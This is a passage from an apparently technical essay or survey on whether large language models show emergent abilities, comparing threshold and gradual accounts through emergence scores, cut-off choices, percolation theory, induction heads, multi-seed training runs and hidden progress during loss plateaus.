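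GPT-3's three-digit addition also fails the test for emergence. Its three scores, which run from 1% to 80%, lie an average of only 0.014 from a straight line, or 0.036 if the axis is logarithmic. Because the test excludes this standard example of emergence, its negative result for CodeGen is weak evidence that emergence is absent there.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used a different measure of shape in their survey of BIG-Bench. As Berti and colleagues describe it, their emergence score divides the gap between the highest and lowest results by the median change from one model to the next, and a result counts as emergent if the score exceeds 100. For 0, 0, 0 and 80%, the median change is zero, so the score is infinite and the result counts as emergent, although another published criterion classifies the same four numbers as non-emergent.

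Berti and colleagues consider a threshold of 100 too strict and propose that emergence scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. Their example is a model family that scores 5, 10, 20 and 90%, which has an emergence score of 8.5 (a gap of 85 points divided by a median change of 10). They think this still suggests a discontinuous jump, but 8.5 is also below their proposed minimum of 20.

### Moving the cut-off from 50% to 80%

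The choice of cut-off can change the result even when the measure and the axis are fixed. The table gives invented accuracies for one model on two tasks.

| Training tokens (billions) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 0% |
| 200 | 42% | 0% |
| 300 | 54% | 1% |
| 400 | 62% | 3% |
| 600 | 72% | 86% |
| 800 | 78% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 94% |

Task A emerges at 300 billion training tokens if the cut-off is 50%, and at a trillion if it is 80%. Task B emerges at 600 billion with either cut-off, so the choice of cut-off determines which task emerges first.

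The choice of cut-off hardly affects the emergence point on a steep curve but largely determines it on a gradual one. If accuracy is rising at a rate of s per billion tokens, a small increase Δθ in the cut-off delays emergence by about Δθ / s billion tokens. An order of emergence like the one Liu and colleagues report is therefore most reliable where the curves are steep or don't cross.

This sensitivity can also be useful, because comparing two cut-offs can distinguish a leap from a slow climb, which a single cut-off can't do. The emergence points of task A are 700 billion tokens apart, while those of task B fall at the same checkpoint. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) extends this idea by varying the cut-off across its whole range. At each checkpoint, it considers the set of abilities a model has at every level of required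 reliability, from 100% down to zero. Lowering the requirement can only add abilities, so the sets are nested, and no single cut-off has to be the right one. A change between checkpoints counts as a candidate for emergence only if it also passes a check that the researchers fixed before analysing the data and comes with an improvement on a separate task. Fixing the check in advance is important because a researcher who has already seen the curves in the table could pick the cut-off that puts their preferred task first.

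Chance errors also cause problems for any rule that uses the first crossing. On a test with 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 75% will score above an 80% cut-off about one time in ten. If its true accuracy stays at 75% for five checkpoints, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is about 40%. More frequent testing therefore makes abilities seem to emerge earlier. Requiring the score to stay above the cut-off at the next few checkpoints would remove most of these errors.

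### Whether every improving task is emergent

If the only condition is a fixed cut-off, every task that starts below it and ends above it is emergent, however smoothly it improves. By this criterion, task A is as emergent as task B. Wei and colleagues wanted to exclude abilities that develop smoothly, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reads their definition as excluding them, because one could have predicted such abilities by extrapolation.

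Du and colleagues' criterion is narrower, since it requires a range of losses over which the models do no better than guessing. The eight benchmarks that improved from the start don't meet this condition within the range of losses tested. But an untrained network would presumably be at chance on those benchmarks too, so if the range included early enough checkpoints, they might also have thresholds, at higher losses.

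A fixed cut-off can also exclude changes that most people would call emergent. With a cut-off of 50%, an ability whose score jumps from 0% to 45% between two neighbouring models hasn't emerged, while one whose score rises from 49% to 51% has. I don't think this is a flaw in the work of Liu and colleagues, because they could have replaced "emergence" with "the date at which a model passes 80%" throughout without changing any of their results. It becomes a problem only if a reader takes "emergence" to mean that the tasks were learned suddenly, which Liu and colleagues chose not to measure.

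## Whether a performance curve can show emergence at all

A fixed cut-off shows when a score passed a given level, but not what changed in the model. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell extend this objection to every definition based on performance, arguing that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish emergence because emergence is a fact about how a system is organised. On this view, whether jumps come from the choice of metric is irrelevant to whether emergence occurred.

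### Fewer variables

A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Predicting its flow from the individual molecules would take six numbers for each one, three for position and three for momentum. Fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Krakauer and colleagues call this coarse-graining. A small set of higher-level variables replaces a huge set of lower-level ones and "screens off" the detail, so someone who knows the higher-level variables gains almost nothing by also tracking the molecules. Coarse-graining does not have to happen suddenly.

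In a language model, the weights and activations correspond to the molecules. Three-digit addition would be emergent if a few internal variables, such as the current column and whether there is a carry, explained the model's answers. An observer could then predict the next digit from these variables without examining billions of weights.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and apply the word where at least some of them hold:

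1. Scaling: adding more components of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation has a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a small internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities.
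5. Generalisation: what the system learned on one task helps it with different ones.

Taken literally, this list is too permissive. Anyone can measure generalisation by giving a model unfamiliar tasks, without examining its internals, so if the fifth condition were enough, benchmark scores could show emergence. Krakauer and colleagues presumably don't intend this, because they also say that any claim of emergence requires at least a coarse-grained description that still predicts the system. Their case against performance curves depends on that requirement. Quanta would be candidates for the higher-level variables in such a description if anyone could isolate them in a large model.

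### Simple parts and rich data

A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed. Its silicon and oxygen atoms are generic, they follow simple laws, and nobody designed them for this purpose. Krakauer and colleagues call such cases "knowledge-out", because complex structure comes out of simple parts. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts each of a model's parameters individually in response to text already full of facts and rules, so an impressive output may only reflect structure in that text.

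Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. Evolution shaped every bird in a flock, but three local rules (keep your distance, match your neighbours' direction, stay close) are enough to explain how the flock steers around an obstacle. The case for emergence is convincing here because it describes both the local mechanism and the global behaviour. For language models, researchers usually have only the behaviour. A jump in the score doesn't reveal the mechanism, and it isn't enough to show emergence, since an ordinary computer program also goes from useless to useful when a programmer adds the last missing loop.

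The distinction is weakened by the fact that engineered systems also screen off microscopic detail, as Krakauer and colleagues concede. A pocket calculator adds by a compact algorithm, yet its addition isn't emergent, because engineers put it there. A compact mechanism is therefore not sufficient for emergence, and how the mechanism arose also matters. Training lies somewhere between design and self-organisation, and Krakauer and colleagues don't say how much the training data must specify before an ability counts as "programmed".

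Krakauer and colleagues find few good cases of emergence. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. But a later analysis described that representation as a "bag of heuristics", and they consider the evidence that the network uses the representation weak. The one example they call an emergent capability without reservation comes from unpublished work on a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images.

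The philosopher Vladimír Havlík, in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also thinks the debate about metrics misses the nature of emergence, but concludes that neural networks do have genuinely emergent abilities. His example is recognising cats, an ability that belongs to no single neuron or layer and that nobody could in practice derive from the behaviour of the neurons. Krakauer and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" can faithfully describe a model's mechanisms. Havlík would consider an ability that resists summary in this way a good example of emergence, whereas they see a reason to doubt it, because no small set of variables has replaced the large one.

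### Several tasks and a shared regularity

*A Percolation Model of Emergence*, by Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, offers a definition that keeps the performance curve but adds to it. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, a capability is emergent along an axis such as data or compute if

- performance on a task that requires it improves discontinuously,
- several tasks show such an improvement simultaneously, and
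- the model learns a regularity behind the data, and the jump correlates with learning it.

The reasoning is that tasks which improve together probably have something in common, and that the model learned it when the tasks improved. In Du and colleagues' experiments, four benchmarks rose above chance at the same loss. This comes close to meeting the second requirement, but nobody has identified what the models learned at that point.

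Lubana and colleagues tested the definition on an artificial language, so that they knew every regularity in advance. A grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech. "Type constraints" determine which words go together, so a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided among ten classes, and each entity goes with a random 15% of the properties in its class. They trained a GPT-style transformer to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences from given words. Every training step used fresh sentences, so the learning curves also show the effect of more data.

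| Training step (roughly) | Regularity the model learns | Effect on the narrower tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Grammar | Unscrambling improves token by token, but performance stays poor |
| 1,000 | Which subjects, verbs and objects fit together | Unscrambling and sentence-building jump soon afterwards |
| 10,000 | Which descriptions fit which entities | Both tasks improve further, in line with the logarithm of the steps |

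The last stage involves more than memorisation. With ten classes, a model that has learned only the grammar will choose a fitting description about 10% of the time. Memorising the pairs in the training sentences would raise this to about 15%, or 20% at best. The model reached 30 to 35%, so it must have accepted valid pairs that were not in its training sentences.

### The percolation model

Lubana and colleagues explain how the model could do this by treating the training data as a network. Suppose the sentences mention men who walk, men who are stoic and lawyers who walk, and a line joins the two words in each pair. A path then runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", so a model could infer that lawyers can be stoic. If telephones appear only with ringing, no path connects "lawyer" to "ring".

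In matrix form, let D have a row for each entity, a column for each property, and a 1 wherever the data contain the pair. The nonzero entries of

(D Dᵀ)ⁿ D

mark the pairs that n rounds of such inference can reach. The entry for lawyer and stoic is 0 in D but 1 after one round, while the entry for lawyer and ring stays at 0 for every n.

A large connected cluster appears once there are enough random lines, as in Nayak and Varshney's network of skills. According to percolation theory, the study of such transitions, this happens at about √(E × K) lines, where E is the number of entities and K the number of properties. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,000 of the 16.2 million possible pairs. Since the model sees more pairs as it trains, the step at which it starts to generalise should be proportional to √K if E is fixed, so a language with four times as many properties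 should take twice as many steps.

The prediction was right about the regularity itself. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, K, models began to match descriptions to entities at a training step proportional to √K. But the ability to unscramble descriptive sentences appeared at a step proportional to K^1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties delayed it by a factor of eight. In the 2024 preprint, this exponent moved close to 2 when the number of entities doubled, while the exponent for matching descriptions stayed at 0.5. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for the unscrambling result. The theory thus predicts how the learning of a regularity shifts, but not when the model can do a task that depends on it, and a benchmark would usually measure the task.

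The theory also fits the definition imperfectly. In this kind of percolation, the largest cluster grows continuously from almost nothing once the network passes the threshold, so the curve bends sharply but doesn't jump. The model's performance at matching descriptions also bent upwards and then climbed gradually. The preprint's definition required only "nonlinear" improvement, which fits this result better than "discontinuous", the word used in the final version.

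Krakauer and colleagues would also object that most of the evidence is still behavioural. Lubana and colleagues measure whether a model has learned the grammar by checking the sentences it writes, though they also report that its attention patterns came to reflect sentence structure during the first stage. They leave the search for such regularities in real language models to future work.

### Entropy inside the network

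Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, propose a measure that does look inside. It uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty (entropy) about another. For each layer of a transformer, they compute

E = I(whole sequence) − average of I(single tokens)

where I is the mutual information between the layer's input and its output. For the phrase "large language model", the first term uses the last position, which has access to all three words. The second averages the results of feeding in each word alone. A positive E means that the layer preserves information about the sequence beyond what it preserves about isolated tokens.

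Their toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer turns one string of random bits into another. Each output bit, taken alone, is unrelated to the matching input bit, but the string's parity (whether its number of ones is even or odd) stays the same in 90% of cases. The matching bits then share no information, while the input and output parities share about 0.53 bits, which is the value of E.

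In eight models with 100 million to 20 billion parameters, the measure E rose steeply between one and ten billion parameters, close to where scores on eight arithmetic tasks began to rise sharply. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* presents E as a definition of emergence, but Chen and colleagues warn that their "Information Emergence" and emergence with scale have "entirely different meanings".

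Their other results support that warning. With GPT-2 XL, E roughly tripled as a prompt grew from four listed items to six, while the model became worse at continuing the list. For lists of countries, its accuracy fell from 88% to 22%. E also depends heavily on the text. The same GPT-2 model gave a value of about 19 for human answers and 39 for GPT-4's. A high E therefore doesn't show that a model has an ability, nor does it identify the higher-level variables that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

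### Induction heads

The 2026 version of the survey by Berti and colleagues turns the demand for a mechanism into three questions: whether a simple internal circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the weights, meaning that once the circuit is known, the weights add nothing to a prediction of the behaviour.

In-context learning, a model's use of the prompt to improve its predictions, is one of the best cases for testing these definitions. For instance, a model may pick up a task from a few solved examples. Part of the mechanism is an induction head, a component of the attention system that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a story introduces "Tamsin Orrell" and later repeats "Tamsin", the head makes "Orrell" more likely, even if the name never occurred in training.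 In the standard two-layer form, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came before, and the induction head in the second layer uses these records to find the match.

According to *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), induction heads appear in large transformers at around the same time as a notable change in the loss during training and a sharp improvement in in-context learning. In small models, disabling the heads makes in-context learning much worse, and changing the architecture so that the heads form at a different time also changes when the improvement happens. The evidence that the heads cause the improvement is less direct for large models.

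Screening off is clearest in artificial tasks. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, transformers learned to continue sequences from Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before. The models first gave every token the same probability, then based their predictions on how often each token had occurred in the sequence, and then switched rapidly to using how often each had followed the current token. If the current token has occurred ten times before and B followed it seven times, a model at the last stage should give B a probability of about 70%. An observer can make nearly the same prediction from the counts without knowing the model's weights.

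The link between mechanism and behaviour is less clear in ordinary language models. Berti and colleagues describe work by Singh and colleagues (2025) on small transformers in which in-context learning appeared and later faded. Only the first layer had changed, and the second-layer heads still worked as before. Predicting the behaviour therefore requires knowing the state of the whole circuit, not just finding the heads.

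Induction heads also form early in the training of models of every size, as long as they have more than one layer. Their formation is a well-documented internal reorganisation that marks a change on a learning curve, but it is a poor example of emergence by Wei and colleagues' definition because it happens in fairly small models as well as large ones.

Another result in the survey, from Yang and colleagues (2025), comes closer to linking a mechanism with scale. They studied how models continue abstract patterns, such as ABA or ABB, with unfamiliar tokens. Attention heads in the early layers replace the tokens with variables, heads in the middle layers continue the pattern over the variables, and later heads turn the result back into a token. They found this circuit in three model families, at sizes from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters lacked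 robust heads for the first step and did poorly on the task. GPT-2 is also older and was trained on different data, so size may not be the reason.

### A jump without a known mechanism

Transliteration from the phonetic alphabet is the opposite case. Berti and colleagues list it among the tasks that may be "truly emergent", because its scores jump even with partial credit, but they describe no mechanism for it. A model might have learned general rules that connect sounds to spellings, which would be a compact description, or it might have accumulated the spellings of many separate words. Either could produce a jump, so we can't tell from the scores whether the task passes the stricter test.

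Three-digit addition is an intermediate case. The survey describes experiments in which language models worked through sums digit by digit and stored partial results in their hidden states, with an important change at around the tenth layer. These experiments are evidence of a mechanism for arithmetic, but they do not show that it first appeared between the GPT-3 models with 13 and 175 billion parameters, where the score jumped.

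Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' list remain untested against the three questions, though interpretability research has begun to supply the relevant evidence for a handful. Anyone who adopts the stricter definition therefore has to leave most of the list unclassified for now.

### Anticipating behaviour

Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release can't wait for that research. CSET gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. Defenders need to know at what scale these attacks start to work, and an attack does the same damage whether the model uses an elegant internal algorithm or many memorised tricks. A behavioural definition is therefore right for this purpose. Krakauer and colleagues give a reason to call a jump something other than emergence, but no reason to stop measuring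 behaviour.

Behaviour may even supply the kind of description they want. They call folk psychology, which explains people by their beliefs and desires, a successful higher-level theory, and people used it long before anyone could examine a neuron. Similarly, a few behavioural regularities that reliably predicted a model's answers across many tasks could count as a coarse-grained theory of that model. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025) points out that such regularities are missing. Benchmarks keep multiplying, but they don't show which behaviours allow models to complete the tasks. On this view, a single accuracy curve falls short because it covers too little behaviour, not simply because it comes from outside the network.

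Evidence from inside a model can also help forecasters. Berti and colleagues report a study by Li and colleagues (2025) of a 7-billion-parameter language model that routes each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. The model's accuracy on new problems kept rising long after its training loss had levelled off. Two measures of how consistently it routed tokens tracked that accuracy far better than the loss did, with absolute correlations above 0.97. The study followed one model through training, so it doesn't establish that the same measures would predict what a larger model could do.

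## Whether a binary threshold and gradual improvement can both be right

People often treat thresholds and gradual improvement as rival descriptions, of which only one can be true. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. According to the threshold account, performance on a task jumps at some scale.
2. According to the smooth account, performance rises gradually.
3. Both accounts describe the same thing, by the same measure, along the same axis, in the same set of models.
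4. Nothing can jump and rise gradually in all those respects at once.
5. Therefore, at least one of the accounts is wrong.

Premise 1 goes further than Wei and colleagues' one-sentence definition, but it is acceptable because it fits their description of the change as a phase transition. Premise 3 is the weak one because it combines four claims, and the contradiction disappears if any of them is false in a given case. Nayak and Varshney note one such mismatch in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*: slow emergence depends on the number of texts per skill, whereas Wei and colleagues' definition concerns model size.

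### One prediction or an average

In Michaud and colleagues' theory, improvement happens in jumps on single predictions but looks smooth when averaged over many of them. A benchmark score can likewise be steady even when the individual answers are not.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their seed. Their accuracy on two sets of science questions was similar, except for two unstable runs at the largest size, but their answers to individual questions varied more. Agreement between runs settled at about 0.5 on Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance-level agreement. If two runs would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%, so two runs with the same score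 can still disagree on 37.5% of the questions.

The κ of 0.5 doesn't prove that individual answers appear suddenly, because small models guess a lot and two runs often guess differently.

### Exact match or loss

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives a binary ability from a continuous score. If Z(s) is the score of a model at scale s, and τ is a pass mark, then

A(s) = 1 if Z(s) ≥ τ, and A(s) = 0 otherwise

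A jumps from 0 to 1 even if Z rises smoothly. A binary threshold and gradual improvement can then both accurately describe the same models, and neither is more real than the other. Exact-match scoring applies this kind of threshold to each answer.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, measured how far apart the two kinds of score can be within a single training run. Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and addition, each at three levels of difficulty. A task counted as acquired once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints. The log-probability of the correct answer passed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier, when accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. For example, the smallest network acquired two-digit addition at step 5,700, so its log-probability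 would have passed the halfway mark between steps 380 and 1,900.

Billa prefers accuracy because a model that gets one sum in ten right can't yet add. That is a good reason to use accuracy to decide when a model gained the ability, but not to deny that the model was improving beforehand.

### A rise one factor of ten wide

Suppose that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + (31.6 / N)^1.91)

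where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 1 billion parameters scores 0.1%, one with 10 billion scores 10%, one with 32 billion 50% and one with 100 billion 90%. The main part of the rise, from 10% to 90%, takes exactly one factor of ten. How sudden it looks depends on the axis.

| Horizontal axis | Share of the axis taken up by the rise | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 1 million to 1 trillion parameters | 17% | A step |
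| Logarithmic, 10 to 100 billion | 100% | A gentle S |
| Linear, 0 to 100 billion | 90% | A slope |
| Linear, 0 to 1 trillion | 9% | A step near the left edge |

The plotted range contributes as much to apparent jumps as the logarithmic axis, which people usually blame. If the range is wide enough, the curve looks steeper on a linear axis than on a logarithmic one. On either axis, the curve never gains more than about two percentage points per billion parameters.

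However, a logarithmic axis can make a straight line appear to bend sharply. In Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023), accuracy is a linear function of the number of parameters, Y = 25 + 0.3X. If X is in billions, models with 1, 10, 100 and 250 billion parameters score 25.3, 28, 55 and 100%. On a logarithmic axis, these scores are almost flat and then rise sharply. In the Windows on Theory post, Barak also describes emergent capabilities as a flat stretch followed by a sharp rise, explicitly in a plot with compute on a log scale.

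Wei defends the logarithmic axis by noting that developers scale by multiplication. Each PaLM model is about eight times the size of the one before, and LaMDA models roughly double. On the S-curve above, models with PaLM's 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters would score 7%, 78% and almost 100%. A company deciding whether to train a model eight times larger reasonably wants to know how the scores will change. But "sudden" then means "within one customary step", and developers choose the size of that step. GPT-3's scores in three-digit addition rise more gradually than the S-curve. On the power law that fits them, going from 10% to 90% takes nearly a thirtyfold increase in parameters.

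### Two hundred runs at each size

Most scaling curves plot one training run at each size, so they can't reveal whether a jump comes from the model's size or from chance variation between runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size, differing only in their seeds. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, written in reverse with hints marking each digit's position, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers varied the number of layers from 1 to 12 and, separately, the number of attention heads per layer.

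At the smallest network sizes, every run failed on the longer numbers. At many of the larger sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the networks grew, more runs fell into the high-accuracy group. The most common accuracy jumped at one size, while the mean accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy changed more gradually.

Suppose a successful run always scores 95% and a failed one 5%, and that the share of successful runs rises evenly from 10% to 90% over five doublings of network size.

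| Parameters (millions) | Successful runs | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 26% | 28% | 5% |
| 40 | 42% | 43% | 5% |
| 80 | 58% | 57% | 95% |
| 160 | 74% | 72% | 95% |
| 320 | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The mean score rises in a nearly straight line, while the most common score jumps between 40 and 80 million parameters. A laboratory that trained only one model at each size would see neither pattern. It would see a single clean jump 44% of the time, and that jump could fall in any of the five gaps between sizes. In 55% of cases, the score would drop back at least once, and the laboratory might conclude that scaling had hurt the model.

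Zhao and colleagues found something similar on a counting task, for which they trained 250 runs per size. With the same data and settings, one seed gave a sharp breakthrough and another nearly a straight line. Runs that share a seed number at different sizes are unrelated, so each of these curves is a series of independent draws. Mean accuracy also fell and then recovered as the networks got wider. The dip came from a lower share of successful runs, though the successful runs themselves improved throughout. Some of the dips that Wei considers great examples of emergence could have the same cause, but nobody has retrained those models with many seeds to check.

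For addition, the runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by a continuous measure, the loss on its worst-predicted token, instead of relying only on exact match. This counts against explaining every jump by the choice of score. At many sizes, some runs had the ability and others did not, which counts against a fixed threshold size.

One abrupt change remained even with 200 runs. Highly successful addition runs first appeared when the networks had three layers, or two heads per layer, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity the task requires. In the counting task, no single-layer network generalised to longer sequences at any width, although all of them did almost perfectly on the lengths they had trained on. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above the minimum, so anyone with one run per size would probably put the threshold too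 high.

### The same split in language models

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started with Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% practice questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all runs scored about 25% or higher. The version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level consistently with 10% practice questions.

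A score near zero, far below chance, means that the model was not choosing one of the options. The split mainly separated models that had learned the answer format from models that had not, so it reveals little about their knowledge of law or history. The split is still real, because the loss on the MMLU questions was also clearly divided, while the training loss of the same 80 runs formed a single hump.

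In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" begins with "Does", the main auxiliary verb, but a network that moves the first auxiliary will begin with "Doesn't". With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70% accuracy, but with six layers, most got everything right and some got everything wrong. The runs that scored zero had learned the wrong rule and applied it every time, so a split between runs can reflect two competing solutions rather than the presence or absence of one skill.

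Averaging over runs doesn't always smooth the curve either. When the researchers increased the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule to 10%, the mean score on question formation jumped from near zero to about 80%.

### When the ability arrives

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the moment in training when an ability appears. They used public Pythia checkpoints with ten seeds at each of the same five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to repeat a sequence of numbers, and they counted the ability as present if the model's top prediction for the last number was correct.

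The point of emergence varied widely between seeds but came earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never reached it, while all ten runs did at 160 million parameters, as did all ten at 410 million. Ten successes at one size don't show that every run would succeed, because even if only three-quarters of runs did, ten in a row would still occur about once in 18 attempts.

To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. Copying the attention patterns of a few heads, up to 16, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the gain. Two of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and to the token to copy. The patterns are sparse, meaning that only a few positions matter. Results were similar on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two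 people received something.

This is good causal evidence about what the models lacked, but weaker evidence that the change was abrupt. The probability of the correct token stayed near zero and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Although probability is a continuous measure, as Baherwani and colleagues point out, a plot of it hides improvement near zero. Going from one in 10,000 to one in 100 lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as going from one in 100 to certainty, but only the second change would be visible on the plot. Late in training, the checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens.

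Even within one task, different prompts had different emergence points, so an average over many prompts would look smoother than any one of them. The prompts still seem to share part of a mechanism, because in the 410-million-parameter models, the heads that mattered for different copying prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as randomly chosen heads would.

The team then trained transformers on artificial tasks in which the correct attention pattern was known. In one, each of 16 output bits was the parity of three of the 16 input bits. The total loss fell in jumps as the network learned individual output bits at different times, in an order that varied with the random seed. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right positions, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately. In a second task, which used a row of 512 cells, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps,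 but the same help shortened the plateau to about 100 steps. Learning where to attend was slow, while the rest of the computation was comparatively easy to learn. The Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the abilities were elementary, so the same bottleneck may not explain the emergence of harder abilities.

### Information the model cannot yet use

A network may also contain the information for a task before its answers show it. Billa tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the correct next token from the network's last layer. The table gives three results for the smallest network, at the last checkpoint before it acquired each task. The final column is an estimate of the share of whole answers the probe would get right, calculated by raising its accuracy to the power of the answer's length.

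| Task | Network: whole answers right | Probe: single tokens right | Probe: whole answers, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 0% | 81% | 35% |
| Reversing five digits | 2% | 83% | 39% |
| Adding two two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% | 42–56% |

For addition, the difference between 43% and 75% may come almost entirely from scoring whole answers in one case and single tokens in the other. Copying and reversing are better evidence, because the probe beats the network by a wide margin even after the adjustment. Billa adds that a probe can, to some extent, learn the task itself. On comparing two numbers, which has only three possible answers, the probe did well even on a network with random weights.

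Billa also measured how many dimensions the network's internal states effectively used for each task. The number collapsed early in training and then recovered, and for the hard tasks the collapse always came before the ability. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the collapse came about 49,000 steps before the model succeeded on a logical deduction task. It has limited use as a warning sign, because the collapse came at step 32 and the recovery by step 1,000, so both would precede anything the model learned late. The 410-million-parameter model had the same collapse and recovery, but its score on the task peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

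### One skill in one run

The two sides could still disagree even if they agreed on all four points and looked at the loss on a single prediction, plotted against training steps on a linear axis, in one run. Michaud and colleagues raise the possibility that on some predictions "gradual progress is impossible". The alternative is that the network learns even a single skill bit by bit, but this progress isn't visible in the loss.

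A learning curve cannot have a literal break, because training changes the weights in small steps and the loss varies continuously with the weights. The dispute is about whether anything builds up during the plateau before the loss drops.

Sparse parity is a good test case because a network that has found, say, two of three relevant bits still can't do better than guess. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many types of network on single parity problems, and in nearly all of them the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly. If the networks had been searching at random for the right bits, a few should have found them almost at once, but none did in a million trials. Training time also depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples the networks saw.

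Barak and colleagues found quantities inside the networks that grew steadily throughout the plateau. They also proved that, when the problem is large, an idealised network trained in continuous time has an error of at least 49% for almost all of training, even though it makes progress throughout. In two of the architectures, however, the error fell steadily from the start, so the abruptness depends on the network as well as on the skill.

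Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found the same pattern in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained to add neighbouring numbers in a list modulo 17. The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150, but the share of attention on the right positions was already rising. Over the whole run, that share rose from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than accuracy did. Strengthening attention to those positions during training shortened the plateau, and weakening it made the plateau longer, so this hidden progress was a cause of the later drop in loss. During the plateau, the network had also learned an easy part of the task, which was to copy the first number as the first output. In multi-digit addition, the corresponding easy part was the final carry.

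*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models (2025)* takes the opposite view. It cites grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right, and interprets this as an abrupt internal reorganisation that the training loss doesn't capture. But the training loss could also miss a gradual change. Billa cites work by Nanda and colleagues (2023) in which measures of a network's internal mechanism predicted grokking before the network could generalise.

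The split between runs that Zhao and colleagues found doesn't settle the matter either. In Nam and colleagues' formula for gradual learning, a skill needs only 4.4 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of full strength. If different runs reached the halfway point at times spread evenly over 44 units, only about one run in ten would be partway through at any moment in the middle of that period. The rest would look like clear successes and clear failures. (This can't be the whole explanation for the addition runs, which had finished learning the shorter sums.)

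Some skills also develop more gradually than others within the same network. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) tracked transformers as they learned to complete algebraic facts from examples in the prompt. The models went through the same sequence of stages across seeds. Their loss dropped sharply as they learned early skills such as copying, while later mechanisms developed more gradually.

The evidence from small networks that researchers have studied closely suggests that networks learn skills gradually, but that those skills improve performance all at once. This counts against indivisible quanta, but not against the power law that Michaud and colleagues derive from them. The argument from small steps doesn't apply to scaling curves, because networks of neighbouring sizes are trained separately from different starting weights. The best candidate for a true discontinuity in those curves is a minimum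 capacity, such as the second layer that the counting task requires. Nobody has trained a large language model from hundreds of random seeds to test whether its abilities have such minimums.

### Four cases, five verdicts

The table applies the accounts to four cases: three-digit addition in GPT-3; a token whose loss drops at only one scale; the MMLU scores of the Qwen2.5 models, which rise steadily from 47.5% to 83.3%; and a task that models learn with only some random seeds. The operational account requires a rule, which here is that the score, or the probability of the correct token, passes 50%.

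| Account | Three-digit addition | Token with one drop in loss | Steady knowledge test | Task only some seeds learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Emergent | Emergent if small models are at chance | Not emergent in this range | Depends on the run |
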